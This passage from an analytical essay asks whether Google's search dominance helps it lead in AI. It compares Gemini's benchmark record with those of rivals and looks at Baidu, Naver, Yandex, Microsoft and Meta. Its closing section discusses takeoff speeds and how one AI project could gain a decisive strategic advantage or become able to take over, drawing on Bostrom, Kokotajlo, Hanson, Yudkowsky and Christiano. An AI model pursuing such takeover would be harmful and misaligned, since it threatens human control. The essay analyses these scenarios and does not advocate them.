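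On that scale, GPT-4 scored 126. The largest version of PaLM 2, which Google released two months after GPT-4, scored 115, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, from December 2023, scored 117. In Epoch AI's data, Google first passed GPT-4 with the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The data leave out Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger model from February 2024 that Google presented as GPT-4's equal, so 11 months may be a fairer estimate of Google's lag.

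By 2023 Google was plainly trying to compete, so its organisation explains a gap like this better than its incentives do. Google had founded an AI group, Google Brain, in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $650 million, and the two did separate research for nine years. In the spring of 2022 they published conflicting results within about a week. DeepMind's study of 400 models implied that a developer should train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Google Brain announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's estimate, Google Brain had used an enormous amount of computing power to train a model that was much too big for its data.

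Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google Brain, became its chief scientist, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. The merger concentrated the scarce chips on a single project, Gemini.

### Two short leads in 2025

Google first topped Epoch AI's index in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 against 142.7 for OpenAI's o1. According to Epoch, o1 had led for a little over three months, the longest lead of any model except GPT-4, which led for about a year. Google's lead lasted 16 days, until OpenAI released o3.

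Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, which made it worse on some tests, and fixed the problem in June. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of models, then ranked it joint first with o3 in *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025).

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 120 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, which means that people should prefer the new model's answer about two times in three. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), attributes much of the improvement to pre-training. Large training runs can become unstable and waste weeks of work, and Google's engineers had made theirs steadier.

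Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.1 on Epoch's index, against 150.3 for OpenAI's best model. VentureBeat reported that it gained 50 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the text leaderboard and 280 on the website-building leaderboard. Those gains imply that voters should prefer its text to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 57% of the time and its websites 83% of the time. Google put the model into Search and the Gemini app on the day of its release, which it had been too cautious to do with LaMDA. OpenAI retook first place after 23 days.

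Google had more chips than in 2023, but so did its rivals, and it had the same search engine and much the same kinds of data. The merger is a likely cause of Google's first lead, though it came almost two years earlier. Such a delay is plausible because a lab has to plan a model, train it and learn from the mistakes before it can do better. The delay also leaves time for many other causes, including better engineering, pressure from ChatGPT and Shazeer's return in 2024.

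### The missing flagship of 2026

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* ranked it third among the 161 models on Epoch's list at the time. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave it 57 points on the firm's own index, level with Anthropic's best model and three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Google promised its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June but failed to deliver it. In the meantime it released smaller models in the Flash series. The first, released in May, ranked ninth of 188, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. In July Google released three more small models and hinted at Gemini 4. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) remarked that the company looked almost quiet beside OpenAI and Anthropic. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic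 had made the ten highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's *Models*.

Coding was Google's weakest area. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that the company's models were roughly six months behind the frontier there, and that coding was using more computing power than anything else.

The internal disputes over chips and bad luck both explain this slip better than a reluctance to threaten search. The failed attempt to fix the model's coding could have happened to a well-run lab with all the chips it wanted. Reluctance is a poor explanation because coding assistants take few clicks from search, and Alphabet was investing so heavily that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, went negative for the first time since it listed its shares in 2004.

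### Gemini 4

Argon was the first of Google's Gemini 4 models. Google gave it to selected testers, then opened it to developers, businesses and subscribers in mid-October 2026, about four months after the date it had set for 3.5 Pro. Argon scored 68.9% on the Vals Index, which weights professional tasks by each sector's share of the US economy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*.

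Google released Carbon about two weeks after Argon, at first only to selected cybersecurity firms. Carbon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Opus 5.5 and two above GPT-6 Astra, and came first on four of the index's nine tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google released a third model, Neon, on 18 November. It scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, according to the recent headlines listed beside Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026).

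Google's own comparison was more flattering. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* describes Carbon leading in nearly every test, including coding and knowledge work. Artificial Analysis found Carbon weaker at programming than Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and behind three other companies' models on knowledge work. Companies choose which results go into a launch announcement, so the outside tests deserve more weight.

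A single model's results can differ sharply between tests. In tests by Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, Argon came first at reasoning about spreadsheets. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that Argon passed 3.2% of attempts at realistic tax work, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8%. Results differed this much even though many spreadsheets are about tax, so it would be unwise to guess Gemini's standing in one occupation from its average across several.

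### The gap in months

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, one point equals about 0.86 months of progress. The table compares some of Google's models with the best rival available when each came out, using Epoch's scores as of September 2026.

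| Google's model | Score | Best rival at the time | Difference | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 132.7 | o1-mini, 136.6 | −3.9 | 3 behind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | o1, 142.7 | +1.9 | 2 ahead |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | +2.8 | 2 ahead |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | −1.6 | 1 behind |
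| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | −7.3 | 6 behind |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 157.1 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | −5.4 | 5 behind |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.3 to 155.1, which is more than three months of progress, so neither of Google's leads is certain. The deficit in May 2026 is much larger than the uncertainty, but the comparison is a little unfair because it uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, in place of a flagship that Google hadn't released.

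These scores predate Gemini 4, so its gap takes some estimating. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Carbon and GPT-6 Astra are close on the Artificial Analysis index, so suppose that Carbon would also score about 169 on Epoch's. The gap to the frontier is then

(174 − 169) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months.

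The weak point is the assumption that the two indexes agree. They did in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on one and four on the other, but Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since. If the guess is off by two points in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about two and a half to six months. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in. It has raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 154.6 to 156, a change equivalent to about a month. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists the highest score of any model as 173.

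A five-point gap would matter to anyone giving a model long tasks. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. But Google had been behind for only about two weeks when Epoch AI reported the new record. Until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Carbon was roughly level with the best public models. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend line for that date, so a lab progressing at the usual pace would have been about five months behind when the model came out.

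Every company in this field tends to lose its lead quickly. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models in November 2025 and 55th of 240 about a year later.

### Faster, cheaper and better at facts

A single index of ability leaves out some things that Google does well. In June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 1.6 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Both of those models scored higher, but Artificial Analysis (2026) singled out Gemini for its combination of speed and score. Carbon costs about $7.76 a task, some 40% less than Claude Fable 5.1, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs about a sixth as much as Carbon. Cheap, fast models are especially important to a company that has to run them for billions of people at no charge. Google faced that problem in search long before chatbots, and its assets probably do improve the speed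 and cost of its models.

Gemini is also unusually good at facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 74% right and Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, got 47%. On MirrorCode, a test of software engineering, Claude led Gemini by 33% to 9%. Carbon later came first on a test that rewards correct answers and penalises confident mistakes. It scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, so it still got a good deal wrong.

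One would expect this pattern if a search company's data improved its models, since that data should help most with facts. The pattern is also new, as in 2025 Mehta found no distinct advantage in accuracy. But search data may not be the cause. Bigger models retain more obscure facts whatever they train on, and developers can train a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Google researchers also put together the test, SimpleQA Verified, from an older OpenAI one. Even if search data does explain the result, it hasn't made Gemini the best model for programming, where the labs have been competing hardest.

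Google has a larger lead in other fields. Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and no other AI lab has a scientific result of that standing from the same period. AlphaFold owed a lot to Google's chips and money but nothing obvious to its search engine, since DeepMind trained it mainly on public protein databases. Google has also released models for images, video, music and robots, some of which need abilities that an index of language models barely measures.

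### Who left and who came back

By the end of 2023, all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google. The company got one of them, Noam Shazeer, back in 2024 by paying Character.AI $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that also brought in several of his colleagues. He became a co-leader of Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. In June 2026, less than two years after his return, he announced he was joining OpenAI.

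The $2.7 billion offer equaled about five days of Alphabet's capital spending at its latest rate. Search profits let Google make an offer that few other AI companies could have matched, but Google kept what it bought for less than two years.

Others left around the same time. David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in February. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Jumper moved to Anthropic in the same week that Shazeer moved to OpenAI. On 5 August, Dean left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Vinyals and two more of Google's best-known engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. All three of Gemini's leaders had left within two months.

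Discovery Loop plans to automate machine-learning experiments and later other kinds of science, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Pichai told staff in a memo, printed in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*, that Google is a founding investor and will also supply cloud computing. As with Anthropic, Google may profit from its former researchers' work without being able to direct it.

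Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on the same day. He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few people reporting to him. Accounts of the reason differ. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) presents the change alongside delayed models and a run of prominent departures. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of general AI. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that he had been moving away from daily work for at least a year and that nobody had pushed him out. These accounts can all be true, since a chief executive who would rather be doing science may be one reason that a product ran late.

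The August changes completed the consolidation begun by the 2023 merger, which had created one lab but left it with a research-minded chief executive and three people in charge of its main model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, now runs the models, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports directly to Pichai. One Google executive told Albergotti that people inside the company expected this to speed things up.

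Gemini 4 does not show that the reorganisation worked or that the departures did no harm. Hassabis mentioned the model in his farewell memo as a work in progress, so Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had presumably shaped much of it. Any effect of their absence should appear in the models of 2027. The press also covers famous people leaving more than unknown people arriving, so a list like this one is bound to make Google look worse than a full count of its staff would.

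### How much one history can settle

Epoch AI's data list 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and August 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. If search gave Google a large advantage, it might have had at least an even chance of setting each record. The probability of Google setting two or fewer would then be about 1% at most. If the three labs were equally good, and each had a one-in-three chance at each record, that probability would be about 14%.

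Google's record is therefore hard to reconcile with a large advantage, but it is consistent with Google being an ordinary frontier lab, or even a slightly weak one. The calculation slightly favors OpenAI. Two of OpenAI's ten records were set by slower, more expensive versions of models that already held first place, and leaving those out raises the 1% to about 3%. OpenAI also released new models more often, which gave it more chances to set records.

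A harder problem is that search may have both helped and hindered Google. Search revenue paid for the chips and the $2.7 billion, but protecting the search business gave managers a reason not to release LaMDA. If both effects were large, they could cancel out and make it look as if search hardly mattered. Google's history shows only the combined effect, and nobody can observe how Google would have done with the same researchers and money but no search engine to protect.

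Search profits may also have helped Google recover more than they helped it lead. A start-up that had trailed GPT-4 for a year, missed the date for a flagship model and lost everyone leading the work would have faced difficult questions from its investors. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day Dean and Hassabis announced their plans, and ten weeks later Google released Gemini 4 to its customers.

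## What happened to other dominant platforms

Several companies besides Google have dominated search in their own countries or held equally strong positions in software and social media. Most have tried to build large language models. If dominance produced the best models, these companies should at least beat local rivals that started without it.

### Baidu

Baidu is the closest parallel to Google. Most estimates put its share of Chinese web searches between 60% and 75% in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Baidu opened a deep-learning institute in 2013 and a year later hired Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google Brain. In 2017 its researchers published evidence that a model's errors fall predictably as its training data grows, two years before OpenAI's better-known work on this. Baidu released its first Ernie language model in 2019 and unveiled a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, ahead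 of China's other large technology companies. It also designs its own AI chips, called Kunlun.

In January 2025, DeepSeek overtook Baidu with its R1 model. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund and had hardly any users at the time. The next month, Baidu announced that its search engine would offer DeepSeek's model alongside its own, Ernie. Baidu had far more click-and-query data than DeepSeek, but that data had not given it a model good enough to do without DeepSeek's.

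Baidu recovered for a while. In January 2026 Ernie 5.0 ranked eighth in the world and first among Chinese models on LMArena, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* (2026). It scored about the same as a slightly older OpenAI model. But by August Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was talking about getting Ernie back into the first tier. 卢 (2026) wrote in *百度李彦宏：目标让文心回到第一梯队*, a Chinese report on that month's earnings call, that Ernie had never held a state-of-the-art lead.

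In November Baidu released a preview of Ernie 5.5 Flash, which the company says ranks second among open-source models on a leaderboard for building websites. Moonshot, a start-up founded in 2023, has done better overall. In early December its Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's ranking of models that anyone can download and run.

Alibaba complicates the comparison because it is also a dominant platform. It runs China's largest online shops and a large cloud business, but its search app, Quark, is small compared with Baidu. Other developers, including some with their own search engines, now often build on Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba also bought about a third of Moonshot in 2024. China's record is therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that search is the asset that matters than against the idea that a large, profitable platform helps.

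Baidu's search business is also no longer a reliable source of revenue. Its online marketing revenue fell 22% in a year, to 11.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baidu (2026). An analyst quoted in etailment's *Baidu* (2026) blames AI answers that replace advertising slots, the problem Thompson described in 2016. Baidu attributes the decline in its newer, AI-based advertising to the economy, competition, and its decision to put users' experience ahead of revenue while it rebuilds search around AI. Google made a similar choice with AI Mode, but its search revenue kept growing.

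This has limited Baidu's budget. It spent $720 million on research and development in the quarter, 7% less than a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $93 million. Its operations brought in about $420 million in cash, less than one day of Alphabet's capital spending.

That explains why Baidu can't keep up with Google, but not why it fell behind DeepSeek, which had even less money. American export controls don't explain it very well either, since they restrict the sale of advanced chips to every Chinese lab, although DeepSeek was less exposed because its parent had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the controls began. Two other explanations seem more promising. A lot of Chinese writing sits inside apps such as WeChat, which block outside crawlers, so Baidu's index covers less of what people write than Google's does. And Li argued for years that companies should keep their models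 closed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba gave theirs away and attracted developers. Baidu changed course only in mid-2025.

Baidu is doing well as a supplier of AI chips. Its Kunlun chips run Kimi K3 and other competitors' models, as 卢 reports, and its revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled in a year. Baidu earns money from companies whose models compete with its own, as Google does from Anthropic.

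### Naver

Naver handled about 61% of South Korean searches in 2022, according to the Korean tracker InternetTrend. StatCounter puts Google ahead there, probably because StatCounter counts clicks to outside websites and Naver sends many users to its own blogs and shops.

Naver was also early. It bought Xerox's European research centre in 2017, and in 2021 it announced HyperCLOVA, a model with 204 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Almost all of the training text was Korean, much of it from Naver's own blogs and news pages. A search company's data should help most in a case like this, because Korean accounts for less than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, and a rival that relied on that free archive would have had little Korean text.

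The advantage didn't last, since foreign models learned to write good Korean anyway. Naver then entered a government contest to build a "sovereign" model, one that South Korea could develop and control without relying on foreign technology. The ministry eliminated Naver in January 2026. ZDNet Korea's *[현장] 네이버, 독파모 탈락에도 '소버린 AI' 지속 의지…한국은행 전용 플랫폼 가동* (2026) reports that Naver was among the top entrants on total score but failed the originality requirement because it had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The teams that went through included Upstage, a start-up without a search engine.

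Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said the decision didn't reflect the company's technological competitiveness, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver CEO brushes off AI project loss as earnings hit record*. The scores give some support to that claim, and the rule about borrowed parts doesn't measure quality. In September, a group led by Naver's cloud business also beat one led by SK Telecom, a phone company, for a state contract to build a cybersecurity model.

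Upstage also entered search without building an engine, relying on Daum, a smaller Korean portal, for pages and users. Upstage's Solar model writes Daum's AI summaries, according to Herald Business' *Upstage, Daum operator AXZ and Furiosa AI launch Korea's first full-stack sovereign*. In July 2026 the feature was still in testing and handled about a fifth of Daum's queries.

Naver's biggest disadvantage is probably its small size. Its operating profit for 2025, a record, was about $1.5 billion, less than three days of Alphabet's capital spending at the latest rate. Naver plans to use 4,000 of its own Nvidia B200 chips for the cybersecurity project, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 deal with Google was for up to a million TPUs, or up to 250 times as many chips. The two chips aren't equivalent, but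 no plausible difference between them would make up for that gap.

Naver seems to have set its ambitions accordingly. It is developing a HyperCLOVA X model with 500 billion parameters, and 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* identifies capable, low-priced Chinese models as its target.

### Yandex

Yandex handled about 62% of Russian searches at the end of 2022. It had used machine learning to rank results since 2009 and launched a voice assistant, Alice, in 2017. In June 2022 it gave away YaLM 100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, then among the largest anyone could download.

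By then Russia had invaded Ukraine. Western governments restricted chip sales to Russia, many of Yandex's engineers left the country, and in 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business. The part that stayed abroad, renamed Nebius, now rents AI computing power to customers that include Microsoft and Meta. Some former Yandex engineers have built a large AI business where they could buy chips freely, which suggests that sanctions did Yandex considerable harm.

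Yandex's main Russian competitor in language models is Sberbank, a state-controlled bank with no major search engine. Sberbank released its GigaChat model in April 2023, a month before Yandex released YandexGPT. Neither company has come close to the frontier, and there is no good independent evidence that Yandex's search business has put it clearly ahead of Sberbank. In early 2025, Yandex began training one of its larger models from Qwen's weights instead of from scratch.

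Yandex has done better at answering search queries. Its AI answers reached 49.5 million people a month in the second quarter of 2026 and appeared on 42% of searches, according to CNews' *Быстрые ответы «Алисы AI» в «Поиске» набрали 49,5 млн ежемесячной аудитории* (2026). Yandex trained the small models behind them from scratch. In a blind comparison, assessors preferred its answers to Google's AI Overviews 56.7% of the time, and 65% on legal questions. Yandex published these results itself, and a test on Russian queries would favour it. Still, a search company's data should help most with answering queries, and Yandex appears to have matched Google there despite being cut off from most advanced chips.

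The war in Ukraine makes Yandex a poor test of whether dominance in search helps a company build general AI. Yandex spent 115 billion roubles (between $1 billion and $2 billion) on capital investments in the first nine months of 2026. Ukrainian drones then hit several of its data centres in October, and the company withdrew its financial forecasts for the year, as CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыкой* (2026) reports.

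### Microsoft

Microsoft offers a cleaner test of distribution, because for several years its assistant and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI's models. Dias writes in Search Engine Journal that Microsoft "already ran this experiment". Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing in February 2023 and could then promote its assistant, Copilot, through Windows, Office and the Edge browser, while OpenAI had a website and later an app. Copilot did not win despite this advantage, which suggests that default placement did not decide the outcome.

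StatCounter estimates, based on clicks to other websites, that Bing's share of worldwide searches rose from about 3% in early 2023 to 4.5% in August 2026. Copilot accounted for 2.8% of the clicks that StatCounter traced to chatbots. Clicks are an especially poor measure of Copilot's use because people also open it inside Word documents, where they may not click through to a website.

Microsoft's own figures are hard to compare with other companies'. The last total it had published by January 2026, 100 million monthly users, covered both consumers and businesses (Jacobs, 2026, *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*). It had also sold 15 million paid seats for the version in Office, equal to about 3% of its 450 million business customers.

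Copilot has grown quickly since then. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October that its daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. He gave no absolute number, and the product now combines several tools, so the count may include people it previously left out. Even if the old monthly total had also grown fivefold, Copilot would have 500 million monthly users, less than half of ChatGPT's weekly total.

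Microsoft is a much weaker test of whether dominance helps a company build models, because it didn't fully try. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing general AI on its own. It also had little reason to spend heavily on a competing model when it could already use OpenAI's and had a large stake in OpenAI.

The weakness of Microsoft's consumer assistant has not done the company much financial harm either. Its *FY27 Q1* results show an operating profit of $45.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion more than Alphabet's. Revenue from Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft can evidently pay for as much AI as Alphabet, even though it has a twentieth of the world's searches and Alphabet has nine-tenths.

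### Meta

Meta has more users than any of the other platforms. In September 2026, an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of its apps, according to Meta (2026). Until that autumn, that large user base had done little to improve its models.

Meta's Llama models were the most popular open-weight family in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 Meta said that its assistant, Meta AI, had reached a billion monthly users, more than a year before Gemini did. The assistant had that many users mostly because Meta had put it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed developers, and Meta's model was falling behind those of Anthropic, which had a tiny fraction of Meta AI's audience.

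Meta then used its profits to rebuild its AI unit. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the unit. It offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its capital spending for 2026 should be between $135 billion and $145 billion.

In October 2026 the new unit released Muse Wonder, which Meta calls its first frontier model. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the*. The order below first place is uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra stood at 57 on the same index when Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon later that month. On a test of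 legal work, Muse Wonder Full scored 13.1 and GPT-6 Astra 8.6, both low marks. Even allowing for a favourable choice of tests, Meta had gone from trailing well behind the leading developers to being close to them in about 18 months.

New staff, new managers and much more computing power can explain this change, but the number of users can't, because Meta had billions both before and after it. Meta's dominance did help, because advertising profits paid for the staff, managers and computing power, which let the company try again after a public failure.

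Meta's reach has also given a quick start to Muse, its new agent for shopping, booking tickets and managing calendars. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada used Muse in its first six weeks. Facebook had about 205 million daily users in those two countries when Meta last published the number, in early 2024, so roughly one in 20 had tried it. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that about a quarter of Muse's users open it on any given day.

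Computing power seems to limit Meta's Muse agent more than demand does. Meta hasn't launched it worldwide, partly because each user costs so much to serve. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* describes plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent completes a purchase. Meta has no search advertising to protect, which may be one reason it could so heavily promote an agent that skips the search results page.

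### The five companies compared

The spending figures in the table measure different things over different periods, so they give only a sense of scale.

| Company | Where it is dominant | Own AI chips | Spending | Model standing in 2026 | Users of its AI products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Search in China | Yes | $0.72 billion on research and development, third quarter of 2026 | First in China on one leaderboard in January; trying to regain the first tier in August | Not given; its main app has 604 million monthly users |
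| Naver | Search in South Korea | No | Not given; operating profit was $1.5 billion in 2025 | Strong in South Korea, well short of the frontier | Not given |
| Yandex | Search in Russia | No | 115 billion roubles of capital spending, January to September 2026 | Good at search answers, well short of the frontier | 49.5 million a month see its AI answers |
| Microsoft | Office software and PC operating systems | Yes | $72.4 billion of capital spending, July to December 2025 | Relies mainly on other companies' models | 100 million a month in the last published total |
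| Meta | Social media and messaging | Yes, but it also buys many from Nvidia | $34.9 billion of capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Near the frontier since October | A billion a month for Meta AI in 2025; over 10 million have tried Muse |

Dominance clearly isn't enough to produce a model near the frontier. Of these five companies, only Meta has built one, and it had to start over to do so. If each company had a 90% chance of succeeding, the probability that at most one of the five would succeed is about 0.05%. Leaving out Microsoft, which hardly tried, raises that to 0.4%.

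The five cases are too few to show whether dominance has a smaller effect, such as doubling a company's chances from 10% to 20%, or leaves them unchanged. The probability of seeing at most one success would be 92% if each company's chance were 10% and 74% if it were 20%, so that outcome would be unsurprising either way.

Dominance isn't necessary either, since OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without a dominant product of their own. But both needed backing from companies that had one, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. DeepSeek is a better example because it had no dominant platform behind it. It was funded by a hedge fund and came close to the frontier without taking the lead.

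Confounding is worst in comparisons between countries. Baidu might have matched Google if it could have bought the same chips, Yandex if there had been no war, and Naver if Korean had far more speakers. Comparing each company with its local rivals removes most of these differences, because DeepSeek faces the same export controls as Baidu and Upstage sells in the same small market as Naver. Those comparisons don't favour the search companies much. However, they don't account for differences in management, so poor management at the search companies could be hiding a real advantage.

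Picking out local rivals such as DeepSeek and Moonshot after they succeeded also makes it look easy to succeed without a search engine or a social network. Chinese regulators had registered more than 300 generative AI services by the spring of 2025, and most of the companies behind them are unknown abroad. Only a handful of companies in the world have platforms on the scale of those in the table. If Google and Alibaba are added, three of the seven have built models at or near the front of the field. No one has carefully counted the start-ups that tried, so there is no comparable figure for them, but their success rate would surely be far lower. Some of that difference must come from money, which dominant platforms have and most start-ups never get.

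## Whether a lead could become decisive

Some dominant platforms have used their money to get near the front of the field, but that is far from a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one, Google would have to take the lead, keep or extend it, and use it against rivals. Rivals would also have to be unable to copy or buy what they needed to catch up, and governments would have to stay out of it. If each of these five conditions had an even chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But the conditions are linked, because a lead that grows quickly is harder to copy and leaves governments less time to react. A lot therefore depends on how fast AI improves once one company is ahead.

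Google does not currently have a lead that could become decisive, since its best model is roughly four months behind the leading one. But the leading company changes often, so Google's current position is weak evidence of whether it could gain a decisive lead later.

### How big a lead has to be

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean an AI system's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He defines the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, lists his three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

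If a takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, so a lead of a few weeks is enough to be decisive. If it lasts decades, many projects will be under way at once, and perhaps none will get far ahead. Bostrom found that in twentieth-century technology races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Gaps of that size would be decisive in a fast takeoff and might be in a moderate one.

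Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, tried to quantify the middle case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), starting from the history of war. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world on several occasions in the past three centuries, though none ever had such a lead.

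If AI brings change like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, then by his reasoning the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between three years and about four months. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over, whether or not it chose to.

The analogy's weakness is that a better fleet also required shipyards, steel and sailors. A commenter on Kokotajlo's later review of the essay pointed out that a lead in software must turn into another kind of power before it threatens anyone. Factories may not speed up as much as research does, in which case a company four months ahead in AI could have brilliant designs but not have built any of them.

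### Whether one project could outrun everyone else

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008, on a blog they shared, about whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from unremarkable to unstoppable very quickly, because an AI that improves itself also gets better at making improvements. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by adding layers of uranium and graphite. While each neutron released slightly less than one more on average, the reaction died away. The last layer, which was like the others, took the average past one. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled every couple of minutes.

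Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small advances across the economy. A project that worked in isolation would have to match the rest of the world's output of ideas, while everyone else kept trading theirs. The first farmers and the first industrial countries gained a great deal, but others learned from them, and no single group ended up with everything.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right about how AI would develop. Frontier models come from a handful of labs using one general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to an economy of thousands of specialised programs. But they need chips, electricity and capital from around the world, and several labs have stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson would have predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson expected the first human-level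 AIs to be copies of human brains, which looks unlikely now, and that Paul Christiano has since replaced him as the main defender of gradual change.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of general AI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He expected this version to already transform the economy and provide military capabilities almost as great as those of general AI. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even this slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in history.

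If Christiano is right, the first company to build general AI will have rivals with slightly worse systems. That makes it hard for a newcomer to take the lead by surprise. It is less reassuring about a company that is already ahead, because when AI is improving quickly, a "slightly worse" system might be several months older and much less capable.

### When AI does the research

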